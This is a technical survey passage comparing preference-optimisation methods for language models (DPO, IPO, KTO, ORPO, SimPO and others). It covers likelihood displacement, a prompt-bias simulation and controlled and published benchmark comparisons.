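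Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the condition for it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. After one small step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss,

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

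where $C$ is a positive number. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much a step that raises one answer also raises the other. If it is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen answer becomes less likely. With $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, for instance, the chosen answer changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$, so the margin grows by $3C$ although both have fallen. If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, both can rise instead. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on Reddit summaries, but the rejected answer often had the longer gradient, which makes a joint fall more common.

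Razin and colleagues show that displacement can happen even with one prompt and one-token answers. They trained small models with DPO on a prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest (averaged over ten runs), and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose.

This happens because a model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector, the hidden state, with a stored vector for each token. Training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Most of what these similar vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may match an unrelated or opposite word better than it matches "No".

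For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden states also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the CHES score. They sum the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, then take the dot product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose.

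Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement in these tests. Yuan and colleagues had shown for simplified models that shared tokens increase $g_w\cdot g_l$. The two findings are compatible, but the UltraFeedback result suggests that overlap in wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement.

Displacement did the most damage in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. But DPO often improves ordinary instruction-following, so Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign there.

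### What ORPO's SFT term adds

An SFT term on the chosen answer is an obvious remedy, and ORPO has one built in. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that combines features of several preference methods, classes it as regularisation. Its effect on a pair follows from the formulas above. If the SFT push is $s$ times as strong as the preference push, the two brackets become

$$(1+s)\,\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+s)\,g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

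In the numerical example, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls when $s$ is between 0.25 and 0.8. Below 0.25 the chosen answer still falls, and above 0.8 the rejected answer rises too, because SFT on the chosen answer also raises the rejected one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such a range exists for any single pair whose $g_w\cdot g_l$ is positive but smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$, though it shrinks to a point if the two gradients have exactly the same direction. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_l\|^2$, the rejected answer rises even without an SFT term, and adding one makes it rise faster. The range differs between pairs, so there may be no single $s$ that suits a whole dataset.

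ORPO's usual settings put $s$ far above the range in this example. For two answers of equal length with a per-token probability of 0.5, $s$ equals $1/\lambda$, or 10 at the $\lambda=0.1$ that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B. At that value, a step on the example pair would raise the probability of both answers. The imbalance should shrink during training, because the average SFT gradient gets smaller as the model learns the chosen answers. Early in training, though, ORPO works well at keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling but does little to keep a similar rejected answer's probability from rising.

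Hong and colleagues wanted to penalize rejected answers only mildly. A model that hasn't had SFT still has to learn the domain, and they argue that a loss based on the ratio of probabilities would suppress the tokens of rejected answers too much. Suppose the chosen answer has a per-token probability of 0.8. A log-odds margin of 1.39 then requires the rejected answer's probability to fall to 0.5, while the same margin in log-probability requires 0.2. The difference disappears when both probabilities are small.

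Tests of the remedy have mostly added an SFT term to DPO. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented the fall in refusals. Training with plain DPO on only the clearest 5% of pairs, those with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did. DPOP, a 2024 variant of DPO that Yuan and colleagues describe, is gentler than an SFT term because it adds a penalty only while the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference policy.

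Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO and ORPO suffer from displacement. KTO's gradient may partly protect against it. KTO's first step is the same as DPO's, so the scores of both answers can fall at first. Suppose they reach −1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, with $\beta=1$ and $z_0=0$. KTO now pushes the chosen answer up 4.4 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. On the example pair, that is enough to raise both scores again, while DPO would lower both further.

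The safeguard only works near $z_0$. At a score of −10, KTO's push is less than a thousandth of its maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues also report that under KTO, the scores of both good and bad answers fall when the learning rate is too high.

### A simulation of prompt bias

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments on language models, pairwise losses often beat pointwise ones. They suspect that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on adjusting the general level of the scores for each prompt, and they built a simulation to test this.

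Each run has 2,000 prompts with two answers each. Each prompt is a random number between 0 and 1. Its two answers are drawn the same way, then centred so that they sum to zero. In the biased version, both answers get an extra 0.9 whenever the prompt is below 0.5. The larger answer almost always wins. A network with one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units scores one answer at a time, given its prompt. It trains on 80% of the pairs for 100 epochs, and accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs in which the winner gets the higher score. Gorbatovski and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1, chose each learning rate from seven values by test accuracy, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds.

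The simulation compared two pairwise losses, IPO and the logistic loss that DPO, SimPO and ORPO share in this setting, with four pointwise ones. It also covered a simple form of KTO, though not by name. One of the pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is $-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l)$, which equals KTO's loss on a pair, minus a constant, when $z_0=0$ and both weights are 1.

Without bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy at every network size. With bias, the results depended on size:

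| Hidden units | Accuracy with prompt bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intervals of the methods overlap substantially |
| 3 | Pairwise losses clearly ahead |
| More than 4 | All methods converge |

Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, using the intraclass correlation. It is −1 if all the variation is between the two answers to the same prompt, and approaches 1 if nearly all of it is between prompts. In the biased version, it was lower for the pointwise losses, which had removed part of the bias, than for the pairwise ones, where it levelled off. Their explanation is that the smallest networks can remove little of the bias, the largest can remove it and still rank the answers well, and those in between remove it but rank the answers less well as a result.

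The simulation shows that a pointwise loss can reduce ranking accuracy when levels differ between prompts and the model is small. A network with a single hidden unit can rank every pair correctly by returning the answer's own number. Its scores would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.66, which a pairwise loss does not penalise. A pointwise loss favours scores centred on zero for every prompt, which requires the network to learn the jump at 0.5. Since even the smallest networks can rank every pair correctly, any ranking errors they make must come from the loss or the training.

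These networks can return any number, so they can shift both scores for a prompt freely, whereas a language model can do so only by moving probability to or from other answers. The simulation also includes the bias in its input. A language model that starts as a copy of its reference policy has log-ratio scores of zero for every prompt, so any differences in level have to develop during training. ORPO's log-odds, however, differ between prompts from the start, because some answers are more predictable than others. The simulation also doesn't show whether a model with billions of weights is short of capacity when it trains on some 60,000 pairs.

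Gorbatovski and colleagues match a network with one unit to a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on UltraFeedback, a network with three units to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, and networks with more than four units to the easier task of summarising Reddit posts. They made these matches after seeing the results, so the matches explain the results but didn't predict them. They also checked the intraclass correlation in the trained language models. It was higher for pairwise losses in the 8-billion-parameter model, as their account implies, but the results were mixed in the other two settings. This fits the idea that pointwise training removes differences in level between prompts, but it doesn't show that removing them lowers the quality of the answers.

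## Controlled experiments: several methods under one training recipe

We can't tell from the formulas alone how much the remaining differences between methods matter in a trained model. Measuring that takes an experiment that gives every method the same starting model, the same data and a fair amount of tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran such an experiment with eight methods and built their simulation of prompt bias to explain the results.

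### Eight methods from one SFT checkpoint

Four of the methods are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues class the other four as pointwise. Two of these are ASFT and APO-Zero, the simple form of KTO from the simulation. The other two are Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO). With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the log-ratio scores of the chosen and rejected answers, their losses are

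$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)+\Big(s_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(s_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

NCA pulls the chosen answer's score towards a finite value, where $\sigma(\beta s_w)=2/3$, and pushes the rejected answer's score down without limit. Cal-DPO isn't strictly a pointwise loss, because its first term depends on the margin, but in practice this term has little effect. At $\beta=0.0003$, which worked best for Llama 8B, each squared term starts with a slope of about 3,300, compared with 0.5 for the first term.

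For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then used each method to train them on the UltraFeedback pairs. The summarisation runs used the 3B model and Reddit posts. The maths runs used Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. The researchers removed the SFT terms from ORPO and ASFT and added a $\beta$ to each. They tried four learning rates and at least six values of $\beta$ per model for most methods. The project took about 651 GPU-days, enough for several hundred typical runs of three to six hours on eight GPUs.

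### SFT inside the loss or before it

ORPO's main selling point is that it needs no separate SFT stage, so Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether it is better off without one. They trained Llama 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the chosen answers as SFT data. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage from the base model, with the SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
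| After an SFT stage, still with the SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| After an SFT stage, preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

SFT alone scored 6.7, and DPO after SFT scored 23.4. With a separate SFT stage, ORPO caught up with DPO on this measure, but DPO stayed ahead (17.5 to 15.3) on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark that uses a judge model. ASFT gained much less from the separate stage.

In the middle row, adding an SFT stage while keeping the SFT term didn't help either method, so the improvement came from dropping the term. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected from the algebra that the term was redundant, but removing a redundant term would have changed little, and removing this one raised ORPO by 10.7 points and ASFT by 5.0.

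The best $\lambda$ for the one-stage runs was 1.0, the largest of the four values tested. The preference term dominates as $\lambda$ grows, so a larger value might have narrowed the gap. In the earlier gradient example, the SFT term is still strong enough at $\lambda=1$ to raise the probability of the rejected answer along with that of the chosen one.

Two other papers compare DPO with ORPO trained with its SFT term. *RainbowPO* started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through SFT and preference training. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on two small preference datasets of about 7,000 pairs each. All the scores are length-controlled win rates, but the judges differ, so only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

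| Study | Starting model | ORPO with SFT term | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 | 23.4 |
| *RainbowPO*, one epoch | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 38.0 |
| Alfano and colleagues, dpo-mix data | Gemma 7B | 21.5 | 31.0 |
| Alfano and colleagues, Capybara data | Gemma 7B | 24.2 | 32.8 |
| Alfano and colleagues, dpo-mix data | Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 |

ORPO trails by at least eight points in every row. In the *RainbowPO* experiment it scored 22.9, the same as Llama 3 8B Instruct before any further training. The evidence from Alfano and colleagues is weaker, because they set $\beta$ to 0.05 for every method. Some code uses $\beta$ as ORPO's $\lambda$, and if theirs did too, their ORPO was close to plain SFT.

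In *RainbowPO*, adding an SFT term to a length-normalised version of DPO also lowered the win rate, from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama 3 70B.

An SFT term is more useful when many labels are wrong. Alfano and colleagues showed this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the true reward is known, so no judge is needed. A simulated four-legged robot that can already run has to learn to run without using one of its legs. Each of the 1,280 training pairs contains one recorded run by this robot and one by an expert robot that has mastered the new task. The experimenters sample the labels from a Bradley-Terry model of the true rewards, then flip some of them. The table gives the average reward and standard error over 25 trained robots. The robot earns 1,700 before training, and the expert earns 3,900.

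| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3,287 ± 62 | 2,733 ± 45 | 2,049 ± 33 |
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| IPO | 3,618 ± 44 | 3,162 ± 66 | 1,133 ± 115 |
| SimPO | 3,683 ± 78 | 2,314 ± 752 | −3,828 ± 341 |
| ORPO | 3,087 ± 322 | 2,841 ± 50 | 1,953 ± 37 |

ORPO does worse than DPO on clean data but better when 30% of the labels are flipped. At that level of noise, plain SFT does at least as well as any of the preference methods, so the rejected runs no longer help.

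A separate SFT stage can be small. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT checkpoints on 1% to 100% of UltraChat and ran all eight methods from each. With 10% of the data, about 21,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best. This may be because a reference policy helps when the starting model is weak, or because each method kept the settings that had worked best after full SFT.

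### Results after tuning

Adding $\beta$ helped both log-odds methods. Compared with the original $\beta=1$, the best $\beta$ raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 8B by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On summaries, the win rate rose by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. ASFT's tuned win rate on summaries was 87.2%, so its untuned rate was only about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. A test of ASFT only at its published setting would therefore have suggested that the loss has little effect.

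The table gives each method's best result. The summary column shows the share of 500 posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset. The chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The maths columns show the average share of correct answers across six benchmarks, which are scored without a judge.

| Method | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
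|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

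All eight methods improve greatly on SFT alone, and the differences between them are much smaller. On summaries, seven of them have win rates between 90% and 93%. A win rate near 91% on 500 posts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so only ASFT clearly differs from the rest.

In the 8B chat results, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The lowest pairwise score is 26.8 and the highest pointwise score is 23.2. The same was true on Mistral 7B, but the gap was smaller, with SimPO's 23.1 just ahead of Cal-DPO's 22.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues also scored the 8B models on MT-Bench, a third chat benchmark, using a different judge, Kimi K2.5. The pairwise methods scored 5.2 to 5.5 and the pointwise ones 5.0 to 5.2.

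The maths results are a useful check because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. At 7B the pairwise and pointwise groups overlap, with Cal-DPO and ASFT (both pointwise) ahead of SimPO (pairwise). At 14B the groups separate, with averages of 32.3% for the pairwise methods and 30.8% for the pointwise ones. This gap comes mostly from the harder problems. On MATH500 the pairwise methods get 54% to 55% and the pointwise ones 50% to 51%, whereas on the school maths problems of GSM8K, Cal-DPO has the best score of all eight methods (87.6%).

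Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, all methods "perform similarly or worse than DPO". The maths results fit this conclusion, since DPO has the highest average at both model sizes. In the 8B chat results, however, DPO scores lowest of the four pairwise methods, 1.4 points behind ORPO. Each score has a reported error of about 0.8 points, so this gap is only weak evidence that ORPO is better, though it hardly supports DPO.

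### Is the pairwise form the cause?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the difference between the groups with a permutation test. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the p-value is the share of these divisions with a difference at least as large as the one they observed. For the 8B model, the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014, on all four chat measures. For the 3B model, it was 0.014 on two measures, 0.057 on length-controlled win rate and 0.44 on MT-Bench.

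The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/70, which it gives whenever all four pairwise methods rank above all four pointwise ones, regardless of the margin. The four measures are not independent confirmations, since they all assess the same eight models.

The test also treats the methods as interchangeable apart from their group label, but losses within a group resemble each other in other ways, and any shared trait could produce the same split. All eight models come from one SFT checkpoint and one preference dataset, so the p-value does not indicate whether the ranking would hold with a different checkpoint or dataset.

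Pairs of losses that differ only in form are better evidence. ORPO's preference term and ASFT's are one such pair, since both apply the same logistic loss to the same log-odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs for the maths task. One uses the score from AlphaPO, which generalises SimPO's average log-probability, and the other uses an f-DPO score that depends on the ratio of reference to policy probability.

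| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version does better in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. This supports the claim that the form of the loss matters, at least for the larger model. In the same table, the choice of score matters about as much as the form. The pairwise f-DPO loss is 4.4 points behind ORPO at 14B, which doesn't fit the conclusion that the score is secondary in general, although it is secondary among the well-established scores.

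The reason for the gap is less clear. Gorbatovski and colleagues believe that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt. A loss encourages such shifts only if it pushes on the chosen and rejected answers with different strengths, and the best settings at 8B left little difference between the two. APO-Zero did best with $\beta=0.003$, and NCA and Cal-DPO with 0.0003. With scores of 50 and −50, all three would push on both answers with at least about 97% of their initial strength, so they would act almost like the linear loss $s_l-s_w$, which depends only on the margin.

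This would explain why three such different formulas scored within 0.1 points of each other. DPO and IPO, at their own best settings, would by then have reduced their push on the same pair to 85% and 80%. They may therefore do better because they push less on pairs the model already ranks well, which leaves more of each training step for other pairs. The argument fails if the scores grew to many hundreds, which is possible with such a small $\beta$. The intraclass correlations that Gorbatovski and colleagues measured at 8B also fit their own account.

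Experiments with losses that keep pushing on pairs the model already ranks well give some support to this alternative. Alfano and colleagues trained simulated robots in MuJoCo with a linear loss that puts extra weight on the chosen run, and it beat DPO on clean data (3,774 ± 102 against 3,528 ± 58). They then took losses of this kind that a search procedure had found in the simulator and applied them to language models, where the losses performed poorly. They suspect that such losses over-optimise when the data cover only a small part of what the model could write.

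In the lay summary on the conference website, Gorbatovski and colleagues write that methods which compare the two answers directly "tended to work better", especially on tasks of medium difficulty. In the paper, they describe the pairwise or pointwise form as the primary determinant of quality. Their experiments support the summary's more cautious claim better.

### What the reported errors leave out

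Error bars in these studies mostly reflect the choice of test prompts. In the 8B results, IPO has a plain win rate of 24.4% with an error of 1.26 points. Drawing 805 prompts at random would give an error of about 1.5 points if every verdict were a clear win or loss, and slightly less with AlpacaEval's graded verdicts, so the reported error is what one would expect from prompt sampling alone. The maths errors are standard deviations over four random seeds, apparently for sampling answers from one trained model. Gorbatovski and colleagues do not describe retraining a language model with a different seed in either case.

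A second training run with the same settings could give a different score, and for some methods the variation can be large. In the MuJoCo table, ORPO's standard error of 322 over 25 robots corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1,600 between robots, nearly four times the gap between the ORPO and DPO averages. DPO's standard deviation is about 290. Fine-tuning a language model for one epoch from a fixed checkpoint is probably much more repeatable, but without repeated runs we can't tell whether a lead of one or two points comes from the method or from variation between runs.

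### What follows for KTO

Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't train KTO, so applying their conclusion to it means extrapolating from related losses. The closest of these, APO-Zero, scored highest on summaries, was 3.7 points behind DPO in the 8B chat results, and came last on maths at 7B.

APO-Zero also leaves out KTO's reference point. Here the SFT data came from UltraChat and the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, so the reference point might have moved away from zero and changed the result. KTO also usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, whereas APO-Zero did best at the lowest rate tested for every Llama and Mistral model.

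*RainbowPO* directly compares KTO, DPO and IPO after one epoch of training from Llama 3 8B Instruct. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 35.6% for KTO, 38.0% for DPO and 34.8% for IPO. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, KTO scored 55.9%, DPO 55.5% and IPO 52.7%. KTO was about level with the two pairwise methods, and whether it beat DPO depended on the judge. *RainbowPO* also cites a comparison of DPO, IPO, KTO and another method on Mistral 7B by Saeidi and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that that comparison used a fixed $\beta$ and a single model size.

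### Changing only the loss curve

DPO and IPO have the same margin and, up to a constant, the same first step, so the derivations suggest that tuning should bring their results close together. Experiments by Tang and colleagues agree with this, as six pairwise losses peaked at similar quality. One model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so a mismatch between labels and judge could not have lowered the results for any loss. But each evaluation used only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for a win rate near 50%, so the experiment would have missed differences of the size that later studies report.

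Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the original human labels, using PaLM 2 to judge 2,000 summaries. Almost all the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar. The losses were also roughly equal when models trained at $\beta=0.1$ were compared directly. Tang and colleagues concluded that the choice of $\beta$ seemed to matter more than the choice of loss.

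Later comparisons of the logistic and squared curves have produced gaps in both directions:

| Experiment | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 8B | Length-controlled win rate | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 14B | Maths average | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| *RainbowPO*, one epoch | Length-controlled win rate | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| *RainbowPO*, three epochs | Length-controlled win rate | 41.9 | 39.5 |
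| Alfano and colleagues, clean data | Simulator reward | 3,528 | 3,618 |

Sun and colleagues found the widest gap between the two types of curve, nearly six points, when they compared their KL and squared distances, although those losses aren't exactly DPO and IPO. Neither curve gives consistently better results, but gaps of three points or more are hard to dismiss as prompt noise. They may come from differences in tuning or between training runs, or from the later stages of training, when the two curves lead to different updates.

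### Seven components added to DPO

*RainbowPO* broke more than ten methods down into seven components and tested them one at a time. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated five answers per prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and the worst as a pair. Training lasted three epochs. The table shows how much each component changed the length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, when added to ordinary DPO (41.9%) and to DPO with length normalisation (44.3%).

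| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.4 | Already included |
| Mixed reference policy | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| Rejection sampling of the answers | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Fixed margin, as in SimPO | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Squared curve, as in IPO | −2.4 | Not reported |
| SFT term | Not reported | −4.4 |

Contextual scaling weights each pair by how uncertain the reference policy is about the pair's tokens. The mixed reference policy interpolates between DPO and SimPO by subtracting only a fraction of the reference policy's log-ratio and making up the rest with a fixed margin. At a fraction of 1 the loss is length-normalised DPO, and at 0 it is SimPO. The best fraction the team found was between 0 and 1.

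The scores have errors of about 0.8 points, so several of these changes could be noise. The larger ones show that components interact, so their separately measured effects can't simply be added together. The mixed reference policy lowers the score of ordinary DPO but raises it by 3.2 points when the loss is length-normalised. Removing this policy from the final combination lowered the score by only 1.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge, and raised it by 0.7 with Llama 3 70B.

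Length normalisation looks more important here than in the experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues. In their 8B chat results, the two length-normalised pairwise methods, SimPO and ORPO, average 28.0, compared with 27.5 for DPO and IPO. Training time may explain part of the difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch, while three epochs give DPO more time to drift towards wordy answers. Length normalisation limits that drift, and in the *RainbowPO* experiments it cut the average answer length from 2,169 to 1,942.

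Some of the gains are no larger than what ordinary tuning can achieve. For the final comparison, the team tuned DPO's hyperparameters further, raising its score from 41.9% to 43.7% and reducing length normalisation's lead over it from 2.4 points to 0.6. Changing the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, added 1.1 points to the team's own method without changing the loss. The final combination of length normalisation, the mixed reference policy, contextual scaling and the new warm-up reached 51.7%.

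SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank by more than half with longer training and further tuning of both methods. SimPO scored 48.0% and DPO 38.0% after one epoch, compared with 48.4% and 43.7% after three epochs and the extra tuning.

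## Published comparisons: method papers, outside studies and model developers' reports

The papers that introduced KTO, ORPO and SimPO each report a win over DPO. The win is easier to interpret if the authors trained DPO themselves, on the same data and with some tuning, than if they took its score from a released model. The papers differ a good deal in this respect.

### KTO's lead over DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that KTO matches or exceeds DPO at every model size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They trained four Pythia models (1.4B to 12B) and three Llama models (7B to 30B) on a mixture of three preference datasets, splitting each pair into two examples for KTO. They trained the DPO baselines themselves, with the same data and general settings. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with target answers from the datasets.

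When both methods followed an SFT stage, KTO was competitive with DPO but not clearly ahead. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was statistically significant at 7B and 30B. The DPO models trained without SFT wrote much longer answers and sometimes made up entire conversations. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that KTO works better than DPO when SFT is skipped, but most people who use DPO run SFT first.

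The experiment also had little power to distinguish the methods on models up to 7B, because preference training added almost nothing to SFT at those sizes. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with rewards of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30B one.

KTO's most striking result comes from the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, which trained the SFT checkpoint Zephyr-β-SFT for one epoch. Replacing DPO with KTO raised GSM8K accuracy by 13.5 points, from 40.0% to 53.5%. The checkpoint had scored 39.0% before preference training, so DPO had barely changed it. On BBH, DPO scored below the checkpoint's 46.3%. This DPO run is therefore a weak baseline, although KTO used the same learning rate, which was probably too low for KTO as well.

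All fifteen GSM8K scores in that comparison are multiples of half a point. A subset of 200 problems would produce such round numbers, but the full test set of 1,319 would not. If Ethayarajh and colleagues used 200 problems, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points. A gap of 13.5 points is still unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be from about 4 to 23 points.

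Changing KTO's settings changed its scores about as much as switching from DPO to KTO did. Doubling $\lambda_D$, the weight on good answers, cut KTO's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 43.0%. Halving $\lambda_D$ cut its BBH score from 52.6% to about 30%, far below DPO's. The headline result uses KTO's default settings rather than the best ones in the table, which counts in its favour.

In the same table, ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$ scored 36.5% on GSM8K, below both DPO and the SFT checkpoint, and 47.5% on BBH, above both. But these runs started from a model that had already been through SFT, so they did not test ORPO in the one-stage form that its inventors proposed.

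### ORPO against Zephyr

For ORPO's best-known result, Hong and colleagues compared their models with Zephyr, a released model that other researchers had trained from Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Hong and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. The second, Mistral-ORPO-β, used a cleaned copy of the dataset. The scores below are plain win rates, with standard errors in brackets. The older AlpacaEval 1 uses a weaker baseline model than AlpacaEval 2.

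| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-β (SFT, then DPO) | 90.60 (1.03) | 10.99 (0.96) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 87.92 (1.14) | 11.33 (0.97) |
| Mistral-ORPO-β, cleaned data | 91.41 (1.15) | 12.20 (0.98) |

On AlpacaEval 2, the two ORPO models lead Zephyr by 0.34 and 1.21 points. The standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points, so neither lead is distinguishable from noise. On AlpacaEval 1, Zephyr beats the first ORPO model but loses to the second, which was trained on cleaned data. The second model also differs from Zephyr in its loss, SFT data and training code. The results do show that training in one stage on one dataset can produce a model about as good as Zephyr.

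Hong and colleagues also trained their own DPO baselines, starting from SFT models that performed very poorly. On the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, DPO won 0.78% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and ORPO won 6.35%, but the SFT model from which DPO started had won only 0.11%, or about one comparison in 805. On Llama-2 7B, the DPO model's outputs "could not be evaluated", and neither could those of the SFT model before it, so the failure began before DPO training. ORPO as published is mostly SFT on the same chosen answers, so its success on Llama-2 suggests that something in the baseline's training setup was at fault.

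Hong and colleagues trained the DPO baseline with one epoch of SFT and up to three of DPO, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1. They trained Phi-2 and Llama-2 with ORPO for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Their learning rate for DPO was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO on 8B models.

A fairer test compared the methods on three OPT models, keeping the base model and data the same in each comparison. Hong and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model based on OPT-1.3B, which they had trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often ORPO's answer scored higher than DPO's.

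| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO loses at the smallest size, roughly ties at the middle one and wins at the largest. Hong and colleagues infer that its advantage grows with scale. Three small models are weak evidence of a trend, and it doesn't continue in the controlled experiments at 7 and 8 billion parameters, where ORPO with its SFT term trailed DPO by at least eight points.

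ORPO's ranking can also depend on the kind of question. On MT-Bench, a Mistral model trained using ORPO with $\lambda=1$ did worse than one trained using ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$ in maths, reasoning and extracting information, but better in the humanities, science and role-play.

### SimPO's tuned baselines

Meng and colleagues claim that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. They compared the methods in four settings, using an SFT version and an instruction-tuned version of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

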